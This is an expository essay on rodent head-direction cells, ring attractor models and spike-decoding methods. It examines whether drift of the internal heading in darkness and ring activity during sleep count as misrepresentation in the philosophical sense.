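# Head-Direction Drift in Darkness and Ring Activity in Sleep as Tests of Misrepresentation

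## Head-direction cells, the ring, and what it is to misrepresent

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire most when an animal's head points in one horizontal direction. Each cell has its own preferred direction, and together these directions cover the full circle. Only some of the cells are active at any moment, and which ones are active amounts to a running estimate of where the head points. James Ranck reported such cells in rats in 1984, and biologists have since found them in mice, bats, fish, locusts and fruit flies.

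In darkness, with no landmark in view, the head-direction cells' estimate drifts away from the true heading, and in sleep it moves while the head lies still. To say that the cells are then mistaken is to make what philosophers of mind would call a claim of misrepresentation, which means that a state has a content and that the content is false or inaccurate of the thing in question. A mismatch between cells and head is not enough to establish this, since the cells might at that moment represent something other than the present heading, or nothing.

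### A compass made of neurons

In *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats. I*, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) let rats forage for food pellets in a grey cylinder 76 cm across and tracked two small lights on each rat's head. A white card on the wall was the only deliberate landmark. Of the 239 cells they recorded in the postsubiculum, a cortical area close to the hippocampus, 61 fired according to head direction. A typical cell was active over a range about 90 degrees wide and almost silent outside it. The rat's position and behaviour made little difference to the cell's firing. Each cell's preferred direction stayed the same for days and was the same compass direction everywhere in the cylinder. If the cells had simply responded to seeing the card straight ahead, the preferred directions measured at different places would have converged on the card, but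 they were parallel.

The card still influenced the cells' preferred directions. In a companion paper, *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II* (1990), the same team rotated the card, and the preferred directions rotated by nearly the same angle. When they removed it, the cells kept their peak firing rates and the range of directions over which they fired, but in 8 of 13 cells the preferred direction shifted by at least 24 degrees. Twice the team recorded a pair of cells simultaneously, and both cells in each pair shifted together every time. Two pairs are weak evidence about a whole population, but *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* reports the same result in every later simultaneous recording that Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues knew of.

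That rigidity suggests a picture. Arrange the cells in imagination around a circle, in order of preferred direction. The active ones then sit side by side and form a bump, and the position of the bump on the ring is the internal heading. The usual explanation of why the bump holds together is that the cells form a ring attractor, a network whose connections hold activity to a closed loop of stable states, along which inputs can move it. (An attractor, in the definition of Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, is the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow.) Cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, and cells with distant ones inhibit one another. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, give the general equation for such networks, which for a ring with an outside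 input comes to

τ ∂u(θ, t)/∂t = −u(θ, t) + ∫ w(θ − θ′) F(u(θ′, t)) dθ′ + I(θ, t)

Here u(θ, t) is the activity at time t of the cells that prefer direction θ, τ sets how quickly activity changes, F converts activity into firing rate, and I is the input. The function w gives the strength of the connection from cells preferring θ′ to cells preferring θ. It is positive when the two directions are close and negative when they are far apart. The −u term makes activity decay, and the integral feeds activity back through the connections. Because w depends only on the difference between the two directions, rotating a solution by any angle gives another solution. If a bump at north is stable, so is a bump 17 degrees east of north, and the stable states form a loop.

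A bump can persist with no directional input. In the model of Skaggs and colleagues, a single cluster of active cells is the only stable state, so the ring always has a bump at some position, even when it has received no recent information about the head. The presence of a bump is therefore no evidence that it carries information about the head.

The connections also correct any disturbance that distorts the bump and so pushes the network off the loop, but they don't correct one that slides the bump along the loop, because every position there is as stable as its neighbours. Khona and Fiete calculate that if each of N neurons has independent noise, the part of the noise that lies along the ring is only about 1/√N the size of the whole, or a fiftieth in a ring of 2,500 cells. But that part accumulates, and the variance of the bump's position grows in proportion to T/N, where T is the time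 elapsed. A large ring therefore keeps a heading well but not indefinitely, and a bump that has drifted looks exactly like one in the correct position.

To work as a compass, the bump has to move when the head turns. Skaggs and colleagues proposed two further sets of cells, one for right turns and one for left. Each of these rotation cells receives excitation from the head-direction cell at the same point on the ring and from the vestibular system, which senses turning through the inner ear. It fires only when both inputs arrive together. A right-rotation cell then excites the head-direction cells just to the right of the bump. The bump shifts right and activates the next rotation cells, so it keeps moving as long as the head keeps turning, and it moves faster when the head turns faster. Stackman and Taube (1998), in *Firing Properties of Rat Lateral Mammillary Single Units*, recorded signals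 that such a mechanism could use in the lateral mammillary nuclei, which have connections to the postsubiculum. Some cells there followed head direction and others followed the angular velocity of the head.

Adding up turns in this way is accurate only if the turning signal is well calibrated. Suppose the signal moves the bump 95 degrees for every 100 that the head turns. One full circle to the right then leaves the bump 18 degrees short, and nothing inside the ring detects this error. Skaggs and colleagues call the mechanism "intrinsically error-prone" and say that deviations must build up unless something outside corrects them.

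In the model, landmarks correct the ring through visual cells, each of which responds when a certain feature lies at a certain angle from the nose and connects weakly to every head-direction cell. A connection strengthens when both cells are active and weakens when the visual cell fires while the head-direction cell is quiet. If a card always lies straight ahead when the bump is at 30 degrees, the visual cells that respond to it come to excite the 30-degree cells, and seeing the card there then pulls a stray bump back. Landmarks need not be visual. Turning a source of odour also turns the preferred directions, though by less, according to the review *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates*. The correction is somewhat circular, because the ring's own past readings calibrate the landmark that later corrects it. Skaggs and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this. When experimenters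 disoriented rats before each training session, so that the card lay in a new relation to the internal heading every time, the card ended up with much weaker control over the rats' head-direction cells.

It is less clear how closely the wiring of real circuits matches the ring model. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, describe three anatomically separate rings in the fruit fly, one that holds the heading and two that shift it, and they find signs of the same three rings intermingled in a single structure in zebrafish. The zebrafish cells are inhibitory, so they don't excite their neighbours as in the simplified textbook model, but relief from inhibition can have the same effect. In mammals, the evidence for a ring attractor comes mainly from how the cells behave together. That is enough for the question of error, which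 depends on the bump, what moves it and what it is for.

### Vehicle, content, target, consumer

A navigator out of sight of land estimates her position by dead reckoning. She starts from the last known point, uses the ship's speed, course and travel time to work out where it is now, and pencils a cross on the chart. Neuroscientists have long used this comparison. The model of Skaggs and colleagues refines one from a 1991 paper with "dead reckoning" in its title. The comparison also helps introduce the philosophers' vocabulary.

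The pencilled cross is the *vehicle*. Egan's *How to think about mental content* distinguishes a vehicle, which is a physical state or structure with causal powers, from its *content*, which is what it represents. The content here is that the ship is at a certain latitude and longitude. The *target* is what the navigator is using the cross to represent on this occasion, namely where the ship now is. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, targets, and attitudes*, bases his account of error on the distinction between content and target. The cross can have a definite content that does not fit its target, and error would be impossible if the two were the same. The *consumer* is whatever uses the cross to guide behaviour or further processing, here the helmsman who steers by it.

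A passenger with a satellite receiver looks at the chart and finds the cross well away from the ship. The cross is *wrong* if an unseen current has carried the ship east. It is *right about something else* if the navigator marked where the ship will be at noon. It *has no content* if a cadet was trying out a pencil. The *observer has misread it* if the chart is an old French one that counts longitude from Paris and the passenger has assumed Greenwich. The distance between cross and ship could be the same in all four cases. Misreading can also occur alongside any of the others, as when a passenger misreads a cross that is also wrong.

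The same possibilities arise for a bump that disagrees with the head, and some of them have some evidence behind them. Lozano, Page and colleagues (2017), in *Retrosplenial and postsubicular head direction cells compared during visual landmark discrimination*, found that head-direction cells in the retrosplenial cortex of rats anticipate the actual heading by about 48 milliseconds. A head turning at 200 degrees a second covers nearly 10 degrees in that time. Someone who compares those cells with the present heading will count nearly 10 degrees of error, while the cells agree closely with where the head is about to point. Lozano and colleagues draw a conclusion about timing, that retrosplenial firing leads postsubicular firing. It takes a further argument to say that the cells are *about* the near future, but it is clearly possible that they are right about something other than the present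 heading.

An experimenter can also misread the cells. Suppose the experimenter turns the white card by 90 degrees and the preferred directions follow, but the experimenter keeps reading the cells by the old preferred directions. The rat's heading signal will then appear to be wrong by 90 degrees. Taube and colleagues thought that only the reference direction had changed, and Khona and Fiete likewise describe the internal heading as relative to some arbitrary external reference. On that view, the rat may be right about its heading relative to the card and wrong, if at all, only about its heading relative to the room. The 90-degree error does not show which of these headings the bump represents. Measurement adds a smaller uncertainty, because the two-light tracker used in the 1990 experiments could resolve directions to 3.67 degrees at best with the head level, and only to 7.34 degrees with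 the head tilted by 60 degrees.

There is a serious possibility that the ring's activity has no content, because the network must always settle on some angle, even when it has received no information about the head and nothing downstream will use the result.

### Darkness and sleep

A rat walking in the dark is the easier of the two test cases. Signals of turning still arrive and the bump still moves with the head, but landmarks no longer correct it. The offset, the angle between the measured heading and the heading read from the cells, changes over time. This closely resembles the navigator's cross after a night of unseen current, so the obvious first guess is that the cells are in error.

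Sleep is a harder case. A sleeping animal still has a heading, which a camera above the nest could measure and which stays fixed as long as the animal lies still. One could subtract this heading from the angle decoded from the cells to get an offset at every moment of sleep, just as in the dark. But the usual link between heading and ring is missing, because the bump moves while the head does not, and the landmarks around the nest no longer hold it in place. We can therefore compare the bump with the present heading, but we need an argument that this is the right comparison.

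Part of that argument has to concern consumers. Preston-Ferrer, Coletta and colleagues (2016), in *Anatomical organization of presubicular head-direction circuits*, traced the axons of head-direction cells from the presubiculum, whose upper part is the postsubiculum, into the medial entorhinal cortex, whose cells help track position. The entorhinal cortex is therefore a candidate consumer. The axons show that the signal can reach it, but not what the receiving cells do with the signal by day, let alone that they do the same with it at night.

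The possibility of error is especially important to theories of content because, without it, representing something is hard to distinguish from merely varying with it. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tried to explain content in terms of information, illustrated this with a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody is at the door, an example retold in Feser (2010). Considered only as an effect, the ring indicates whatever caused it, including the fault, so it isn't false. We call it a false signal that someone has pressed the button because we gave the bell the purpose of signalling that. Dretske hoped that living things have natural functions that could supply such a standard without us.

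The same deflationary argument applies to the bump. It varies less reliably with heading in the dark than in the light, but it still varies reliably with a more complicated quantity, heading plus all the slippage since the lights went out, and it is never wrong about that quantity. If content were just covariation, we could redescribe every drift this way, and no animal would ever misrepresent its heading. A theory that allows for error needs a standard that stays fixed when the covariation lapses, and the usual candidates are function, use and history. *Representation and rationality* adds that a system's ability to detect its own errors is evidence for which content it has. The bump's return to alignment with the card when the lights come back on may not be error detection, though it can look like it. In the model of Skaggs and colleagues, the card only adds excitation at one point of the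 ring, and the bump moves there without anything comparing the two positions.

A theory can also make error too easy to find. If any angle we can decode from the cells counts as representing the current heading, then a sleeping mouse is wrong about where its head points for much of the night. A mismatch between the decoded angle and the actual heading seems too little evidence for that conclusion. So darkness mainly tests whether a theory allows for error, while sleep tests whether the theory limits what counts as error.

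Whichever theory of content one favours, researchers must first be able to decode an angle from the cells and check that the decoding is sound. Otherwise they will mistake a fault in the method for a fault in the animal. They then need to measure how far, and in what way, the angle departs from the head's direction, and after that find out what uses the angle, if anything does. Theories of content come last because they disagree about how much function, use and history each contribute, and that disagreement depends on having these facts.

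## Reading a heading from the ring and checking the reading

Researchers cannot observe the bump directly in a mammal. They record when some tens or hundreds of cells are active and use a decoder to convert those times into an angle. They fit the decoder while a tracking device measures the animal's true heading. Claims about drift and about sleep both depend on applying the decoder later, when the relationship between the cells' activity and the animal's heading may have changed.

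### From spikes to an angle

Fitting starts with a tuning curve for each cell, measured while the animal is awake and can see landmarks. The curve f_i(θ) gives cell i's average firing rate at heading θ. With the circle divided into bins, the rate for each bin is the number of spikes the cell fired while the head was in that bin, divided by the time the head spent there.

To decode a later moment, count the spikes n_i that each cell fires in a short window of length τ, and find the heading that would make those counts most probable. The standard assumptions are that each count follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ f_i(θ), and that the cells vary independently around their means. The probability of all the counts together is then a product over cells:

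P(n | θ) = Π_i [τ f_i(θ)]^(n_i) e^(−τ f_i(θ)) / n_i!

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms without θ make no difference to which heading wins. That leaves the score

L(θ) = Σ_i n_i log f_i(θ) − τ Σ_i f_i(θ)

and the decoded heading is the θ with the highest score. The first sum is large at headings where the cells that fired usually fire a lot. The second lowers the score of headings at which the recorded cells should have produced many spikes between them.

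This example uses four invented cells whose preferred directions are north, east, south and west. Each fires 41 spikes per second at its preferred direction, 21 at 45 degrees to either side, and 1 everywhere else. Spikes are counted over a 0.1-second window. The table gives the scores of eight candidate headings for three sets of spike counts, with the counts listed in the order north, east, south, west.

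| Heading | Rates of the four cells | Score for 3, 2, 0, 0 | Score for 3, 0, 2, 0 | Score for 0, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 41, 1, 1, 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | −4.4 |
| North-east | 21, 21, 1, 1 | 10.8 | 4.7 | −4.4 |
| East | 1, 41, 1, 1 | 3.0 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| South-east | 1, 21, 21, 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −4.4 |
| South | 1, 1, 41, 1 | −4.4 | 3.0 | −4.4 |
| South-west | 1, 1, 21, 21 | −4.4 | 1.7 | −4.4 |
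| West | 1, 1, 1, 41 | −4.4 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| North-west | 21, 1, 1, 21 | 4.7 | 4.7 | −4.4 |

When the north cell fires three spikes and the east cell fires two, north-east scores 3 log 21 + 2 log 21 − 0.1 × 44 = 10.8. North has the next-highest score, 6.7. The scores are natural logarithms, so the difference of 4.1 means north-east is about 60 times as likely as north.

Actual decoders differ from this recipe in places. In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) used calcium imaging, in which active cells light up, to record from the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus in mice, which relays the head-direction signal to the cortex. They replaced the Poisson distribution with one that suits the imaging signal. In *Coordinated head direction representations in mouse anterodorsal thalamic nucleus and retrosplenial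 cortex*, van der Goes, Voigts and colleagues (2024) fitted weighted sums of firing rates to the sine and cosine of the heading, then computed the angle from them. Like the simple version, both methods return an angle for almost any activity.

### An angle for almost any activity

In the last column of the table, no cell fires, so the first sum is zero. The four tuning curves add up to 44 spikes per second at every heading, so every heading gets the same score and none is more likely than another. Software that searches for the highest score will still return a heading, usually the first angle on its list.

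If the tuning curves cover the circle unevenly, the decoder picks out a single heading even for a window with no spikes. The score for such a window is −τ Σ f_i(θ), which is highest where the recorded cells together fire least. If the electrode happened to miss the cells that prefer west, every silent window would decode as west. In non-REM sleep, when the population can fall almost silent, this kind of decoder could return a steady heading that only reflects a gap in the sample of recorded cells.

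An obvious safeguard is to look at total activity, which the decoded angle largely ignores. Doubling every count in the example doubles the first sum and leaves the winning heading where it was. Ajabi and colleagues therefore measure activity separately. They assume that each cell's activity r_i equals its tuning curve at the decoded heading multiplied by a common factor α, plus noise. The α that minimises the squared error is

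α = Σ_i r_i f_i(θ) / Σ_i f_i(θ)²

and its value relative to a baseline period is the network gain. The counts 3, 2, 0, 0 correspond to rates of 30, 20, 0 and 0 spikes per second, which give α = 1.19 at north-east. In silence α is zero, and the angle is worthless.

The sharpness of the likelihood depends on how much better the best heading fits than the others. A single spike from the south cell makes south the best heading, but only about twice as likely as south-east or south-west. An experimenter who records only the best heading will treat this reading the same as the 60-to-1 reading.

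Neither check catches the counts 3, 0, 2, 0, where cells with opposite preferences fire together. North is the most likely heading, 7 times as likely as its neighbours and 41 times as likely as south, and α is an unremarkable 0.74. Yet an animal facing north should almost never produce this pattern, because its south cell would fire two or more spikes in only about one window in 200. Comparing likelihoods shows which heading fits the counts best, but not how well it fits them.

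The shape of the bump does reveal the problem. Ajabi and colleagues reconstruct it as

A(θ) = Σ_i f_i(θ) r_i / Σ_i f_i(θ)

which is an average of the cells' activity, weighted by how strongly each cell is tuned to θ. For 3, 2, 0, 0 the result is a single hump that extends from north to east and falls to about 1 in the south and west. For 3, 0, 2, 0 there are two humps, 28 high at north and 19 at south, with almost nothing between them. A ring attractor of the usual kind holds only one bump, so a second one means that something is wrong with the recording or with the picture of a single heading.

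One can also split the cells at random into two halves, each with enough cells to cover the circle, and decode each half separately. If each half gives the true heading, plus a displacement s that both halves share, plus its own noise, then subtracting one angle from the other leaves only the noise. The disagreement between the halves estimates the decoder's noise even in sleep, when a comparison with the head would assume the point at issue. If the halves agree closely with each other but not with the head, decoder noise is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

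Van der Goes and colleagues did something similar with two brain regions, the anterodorsal nucleus and the retrosplenial cortex. While a landmark light stayed on, the offsets they decoded from the two regions correlated at only 0.28, though this was higher than for shuffled data. When they moved the light in other trials, the average rotations decoded from the two regions correlated at 0.74. Slow shifts seem to have been largely shared by both regions, while much of the rapid fluctuation appeared in only one region's reading. The cortical reading was also noisier, which by itself would lower the correlation.

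### Finding the ring first

The likelihood decoder assumes that heading is the variable to look for, because every tuning curve is computed from the measured heading. Unsupervised methods use only the activity, treating the activity of N cells at one moment as a point in N-dimensional space. If the cells follow a single circular variable, the points from a whole session should lie near a closed loop, called the ring manifold, which may be crumpled.

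To test for a loop, researchers surround each point with a ball and grow the balls until they merge. Accidental holes between the balls soon fill, while a ring leaves a hole that persists over a wide range of ball sizes. Researchers then fit a closed curve through the points and mark it off in equal lengths from 0 to 360 degrees. The angle for any later state is the mark at the nearest point on the curve. The curve has no natural zero or clockwise direction, so before comparing its angle with the head's, researchers choose both using the measured heading, which they don't otherwise use to calculate the angle.

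Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, reached a similar result by a different method. They used an algorithm that places similar activity patterns close together in a space of few dimensions, and found a ring in mouse recordings from waking and, separately, from REM sleep. They then derived tuning curves from the REM data alone and used them to decode the awake animal's heading, up to the same two choices. Researchers usually go from waking to sleep, where they have no independent heading to check the result against. Rubin and colleagues went from sleep to waking, so they could check their decoded angles against the animal's actual heading.

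Another check is to compare how well the angle read from the ring and the measured heading explain the cells' activity. Cells with similar preferred directions rise and fall together, and the angle they follow should explain this covariation. In a 31-minute waking recording from the anterodorsal nucleus of one mouse, removing the effect of the ring angle left 6% of the covariation, while removing the effect of the measured heading left 25%.

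If each cell simply followed the head with its own independent noise, an accurate measurement of the head's angle should explain the cells' covariation at least as well as an angle estimated from the noisy cells themselves. The measured angle did worse, which suggests that the cells share an internal angle that sometimes differs from the head's. But part of the ring angle's advantage is built in, because the angle at each moment is estimated from the same activity it is then used to explain. A stricter test would decode the angle from all cells but one and use it to predict the one left out. The ring angle also explained individual cells significantly better than the measured head angle in only two mice, and not in a third, which had only ten cells.

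The unsupervised angle depends less on the experimenter's assumptions, but it doesn't by itself show what the ring's activity follows. A loop of activity could equally follow the time of day or the phase of a stride. Only the match with the measured head direction in waking connects this loop with heading.

### How large an offset is worth explaining

The offset is never exactly zero, even in a well-lit arena with a stable landmark. In other conditions, an offset can be called an error only if it is larger than the usual offset in that arena.

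Ajabi and colleagues recorded up to 255 cells at once and combined the likelihoods from five video frames, about a sixth of a second, to read the heading. They report a median absolute error of 5.96 degrees on baseline data they had not used for fitting. Half of all baseline readings were therefore off by about 6 degrees or more, so a single offset of that size is within the method's normal error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 2.9 times the median, or about 17 degrees, so a single reading would be unusual only if it were off by more than that.

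Senzai and Scanziani (2022), in *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements*, recorded 30 to 72 head-direction cells in each of six mice and decoded heading with an average error of 10.2 degrees. By the same rule of thumb, their limit for a single reading is nearly 30 degrees. They then applied the decoder to REM sleep and called its output the virtual heading. The 10.2-degree average applies to sleep only if the cells keep their tuning and their usual amount of noise.

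Van der Goes and colleagues decoded heading from between 3 and 30 thalamic cells in bins of 20 milliseconds, with a median error of 36.3 degrees. Random guessing would give 90 degrees, so the decoder was informative, but an error of more than 100 degrees in a single reading would not be unusual. The team had already excluded sessions whose error was not clearly below that of shuffled data. The error rose from 33.4 degrees when the head turned slowly to 39.4 when it turned faster than 30 degrees a second.

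These figures can't be used to rank the three laboratories' methods, because the recordings differ in the number of cells and the length of the window. For independent Poisson cells, the variance of the best possible estimate is about 1/(τ Σ f_i′(θ)²/f_i(θ)), where τ is the length of the window and f_i′ is the slope of the tuning curve f_i. Doubling either the window or the number of similar cells therefore halves the variance. But the heading can change more during a longer window. A head turning at 200 degrees a second covers 33 degrees in a sixth of a second.

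Averaging makes much smaller offsets detectable. Averaging m readings with independent errors reduces the error by a factor of √m, so 25 readings would lower a limit of 105 degrees to 21. Van der Goes and colleagues smoothed their traces over five seconds, and when they compared the timing of shifts in the two regions, they used only trials in which the thalamic heading had moved by at least 17.2 degrees on average. A noisy decoder can therefore provide evidence of a slow, large drift, but not of where the bump was at a particular instant.

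The baseline error includes tracking errors and any real wandering of the bump, so it overstates the decoder's own noise. But Ajabi and colleagues found that activity falls when the landmark disappears, and fewer spikes make the reading noisier, so a limit set in the light may be too lenient in the dark.

### Offsets that come from something else

Even a large and reliable offset can have a cause other than drift, such as anticipatory firing, which Ajabi and colleagues found in their thalamic cells, as Lozano and colleagues had in the retrosplenial cortex. This offset changes sign when the head turns the other way and shrinks when the cells are compared with the heading a few hundredths of a second later. It vanishes when the head is still, whereas accumulated drift remains.

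Timing faults in the equipment can look the same. If the head is turning at 200 degrees a second and the video runs at 30 frames a second, a one-frame misalignment between the video and the neural recording shifts the apparent heading by almost 7 degrees. A tracking light knocked askew instead adds a constant offset. This alters only the measured heading, so the bump will look normal, and finding the fault requires a second tracker or an inspection of the light.

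The choice of cells can also create an apparent error. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded from rats in the parasubiculum, a neighbour of the entorhinal cortex. Many direction-tuned cells there fire in step with the theta rhythm, a brain oscillation of about eight cycles a second. The direction that Vollan and colleagues decoded from these cells pointed about 20 degrees to the left of the head on one cycle and about 20 degrees to the right on the next, while classical head-direction cells in the same recordings kept following the head. A researcher who mixed the two populations, or mistook one for the other, would decode a heading that seemed wrong by about 20 degrees several times a second, though averaging over half a second would hide the error.

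A shift of the whole reference frame is the hardest case because it passes every check. When van der Goes and colleagues rotated the landmark light, the preferred directions of thalamic cells moved together. Across 603 pairs of cells, the angle between the two preferred directions before the rotation correlated at 0.91 with the angle afterwards. Ajabi and colleagues made a landmark reappear 90 degrees from its old position and saw the bump move through all the intermediate angles, without a second bump appearing. After such a shift, the bump has its normal shape, the likelihood is sharp and the two halves of the population give the same angle, yet a decoder fitted beforehand returns an angle that differs from the measured heading by the full rotation. Further decoding cannot show whether the ring represents heading relative to the room or to the landmark.

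## How the internal heading drifts in darkness

The drift in darkness comes partly from noise, partly from a badly calibrated turning signal, and partly from landmarks the animal saw earlier. The bump's behaviour in the dark therefore depends on what the experimenter did before turning off the lights.

### Adding up the error

Let θ be the direction of the head and φ the direction given by the bump, with right turns positive and full turns counted on past 360 degrees. If the head turns at speed ω, the bump moves at

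dφ/dt = gω + b + σξ(t)

Here g is the turning gain, the number of degrees the bump moves for each degree the head turns. (It is unrelated to network gain.) The bias b is a steady slide that continues even when the head is still, and σξ(t) is random jitter. The offset is then ε = θ − φ, and adding up both motions from the moment the lights go out gives

ε(t) = ε(0) + (1 − g)Θ(t) − bt − σW(t)

where Θ(t) is the net turn so far and W(t) is a random walk. W averages zero over many dark periods and its variance equals the elapsed time, so the last term has variance σ²t.

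Suppose a mouse spends 120 seconds in the dark and turns a net 720 degrees to the right, with a turning gain of 0.95. The bump moves only 684 degrees, which leaves the head 36 degrees ahead of it. If the bump also slides left at 0.1 degrees per second, the offset grows by 12 degrees to 48. With σ² at 0.3 square degrees per second, the random part of the drift has a variance of 36 square degrees and a standard deviation of 6 degrees. About 95% of such dark periods would then end with an offset between 36 and 60 degrees. If the bump slid right instead, it would cancel part of the gain error, and the range would be 12 to 36 degrees.

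The gain error depends on net turning, so it disappears if the mouse turns the 720 degrees back, provided the gain is the same in both directions. With a gain of 0.95 to the right and 0.97 to the left, a mouse that turns 3,600 degrees each way ends up with an offset of 72 degrees, although its net turn is zero. The bias grows in proportion to time, and the random part with the square root of time. In the example, the bias and the standard deviation of the random part are both 3 degrees after 30 seconds, but after ten minutes they are 60 and 13 degrees.

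Researchers can't distinguish a bias from noise in a single dark period, because a random walk often drifts one way for a while. Over 40 dark periods, the random parts in the example would average to within about a degree of zero, so a 12-degree drift common to all the periods would be easy to detect. They can estimate the turning gain by comparing changes in the offset with the animal's turns at the time.

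### Random drift and the fall in activity

Ajabi and colleagues placed mice on a wall-less platform 20 cm across, inside a cylindrical LED screen with a dome over it. The only visual cue was a white vertical stripe on the screen. They operated on twelve mice but found enough head-direction cells to continue in only three. The main experiment had 42 sessions. After a baseline period with the stripe, the screen went dark for two minutes, and then the stripe reappeared for two minutes, 90 degrees from its old position. Each session repeated this cycle four times.

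Drift increased in the dark, and the offsets from different dark periods spread further apart over time, as a random walk predicts. Ajabi and colleagues had smoothed the traces over ten seconds, so the decoder's rapid noise is unlikely to explain the spread. In the first dark period, before any shift of the stripe, the bump wandered around its original orientation and favoured neither direction. This counts against a large bias, but the averaging method weakens that evidence. The team flipped the traces from sessions with clockwise shifts before averaging, which would have partly cancelled out a drift that always went to the right.

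Network gain fell abruptly when the stripe disappeared. Ajabi and colleagues had expected this because they reasoned that a less active network has a lower signal-to-noise ratio, which makes the bump easier to displace. In the equation, lower activity would mean a larger σ. The timing fits this explanation, but both changes follow the removal of the stripe, and one may not have caused the other.

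Recordings with electrodes show a smaller drop. When Van der Goes and colleagues turned off their landmark light, the median peak firing rate of thalamic head-direction cells fell from 62.5 to 57.6 spikes a second, while the average rate of all the thalamic cells they recorded did not change significantly. Darkness therefore seems to lower the bump somewhat without silencing the ring, which leaves plenty of activity for decoding.

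Grid cells provide a purer case of random drift. These neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex fire at many regularly spaced places, which together form a hexagonal lattice. Wen, Sorscher and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments*, recorded them in mice that ran in complete darkness with their heads fixed. If the cells tracked the run perfectly, their activity would follow a straight line through the lattice, but the angle of the line wandered by an amount that grew with the square root of the distance run. Because the mice could not turn their heads, an error in turning gain from real head turns cannot explain this drift.

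Wen and colleagues put the diffusion constant D for the grid's orientation at 1.16 square degrees per metre. If D follows the usual convention in physics, where the variance is 2D times the distance, the standard deviation is 15 degrees after 100 metres. If D is the variance per metre, the standard deviation is 11 degrees. This drift is evidence about the head-direction ring only if the grid takes its orientation from the ring. The rate also can't be compared with a rate per second without knowing how fast the mice ran.

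### Drift towards an earlier orientation

In the experiment by Ajabi and colleagues, the drift was less random in the later dark periods. After the first shift of the stripe, the bump had followed it to 90 degrees from its original orientation. In the next two minutes of darkness, the bump drifted back towards that orientation, against the direction of the shift. After the second shift, the bump was 180 degrees from its original orientation, equally far either way, and it drifted onwards in the direction the stripe had moved. After the third shift, continuing in that direction was the shorter way back, and the bump drifted that way again.

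The error equation has no term for this. The simplest one to add to the rate of change of the offset is −k(ε − m), where m is the offset that matches the bump's earlier alignment and k is the strength of the pull. The next table uses the invented mouse's bias and noise, leaves out turning, and sets the pull's time constant, 1/k, to one minute. The bump starts at its earlier alignment.

| Time in the dark | Bias, no pull | Random part (s.d.), no pull | Bias, with pull | Random part (s.d.), with pull |
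|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3° | 3° | 2.4° | 2.4° |
| 2 minutes | 12° | 6° | 5.2° | 3.0° |
| 10 minutes | 60° | 13.4° | 6.0° | 3.0° |

When there is a pull on the bump, both kinds of error level off instead of growing. A modest offset after a long time in the dark therefore doesn't prove that the ring adds up turns accurately, because such a pull may have limited the error.

The pull towards the original orientation depends on how long the rotated stripe is shown. In another 18 sessions, Ajabi and colleagues showed it for only 20 seconds at a time. The bump still followed the stripe, but once the stripe was gone, the bump returned towards its original orientation much more strongly than after a two-minute exposure. They propose that connections between head-direction cells and the unchanged features of the chamber strengthen when both are active together. Twenty seconds is too short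 to change the old connections much, but two minutes is long enough for new ones to form and the old ones to weaken. A model of the ring with this kind of learning added produced both results.

If that is right, the mouse must still have been able to sense some of those features in the dark. The stripe was off, so it could not have moved the bump. The platform and its bedding were still there and probably smelled the same.

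In the dark, network gain fell least when the bump pointed towards the stripe's former place on the ring, and much more when it pointed the other way. In the baseline, with the stripe visible, gain had been equal in all directions. After the 20-second exposures, extra peaks appeared 90 degrees to either side, matching the positions the stripe had alternated between. Ajabi and colleagues call this pattern a memory trace. They suggest that it stabilises the heading by keeping gain high near the old landmark, but leave open whether it helps guide the animal.

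### A badly calibrated sense of turning

The most direct way to measure the turning gain is to spin an animal at a known speed. In *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022) fixed rats' heads to a motorised turntable and spun them for a minute at about 186 degrees a second. On each revolution the head-direction cells fired slightly later than on the one before, as they would if the bump were falling behind. During the first six revolutions in the dark, the heading signalled by the cells fell behind by 4.99 degrees a second in clockwise rotation and 3.92 in anticlockwise rotation, which correspond to turning gains of 0.973 and 0.979. At these rates, the bump would be 58 or 45 degrees behind after six revolutions, which take less than 12 seconds.

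The cells fell behind by about as much with the lights on as in darkness, so visible landmarks did not correct the error at that speed. When Grieves and colleagues spun rats that were free to move on a platform, the steady lag did not appear. The turning gain therefore seems to depend on which movement signals reach the ring, so a value measured in a restrained animal may not apply to a walking one.

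When the turntable stopped in the dark, the cells in the restrained rats fired another three to five bursts over the next few seconds, at first at about the frequency of the rotation and then at increasingly long intervals. If each burst marks one passage of the bump over a cell's preferred direction, the bump went round at least two to four more times while the head was still. Grieves and colleagues attribute the bursts to a brain mechanism that prolongs signals from the inner ear after rotation. The bursts did not occur in the light or in rats that could move freely.

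Visual experience can also change the calibration. Ajabi and colleagues moved their stripe steadily round the screen for seven minutes, at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. The bump followed it throughout, although the inner ear signalled no such rotation. After the stripe disappeared, the bump kept rotating in the same direction at a similar speed. A drift of 3 degrees a second is 30 times the bias in the invented example and would shift the internal heading by 180 degrees in a minute.

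Part of this movement could have been the pull towards the original orientation. The slow stripe covered 630 degrees, so the original orientation lay 90 degrees further on in the same direction, and the pull towards it and an after-effect of the rotation would both have moved the bump the same way. The fast stripe covered 1,260 degrees and ended opposite its starting point, so the two ways back were equally long. The fast sessions are therefore better evidence that the rotation itself left an after-effect. The bump also drifted faster in the first minute of darkness after the fast stripe than after the slow one, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.039, with no correction for multiple tests).

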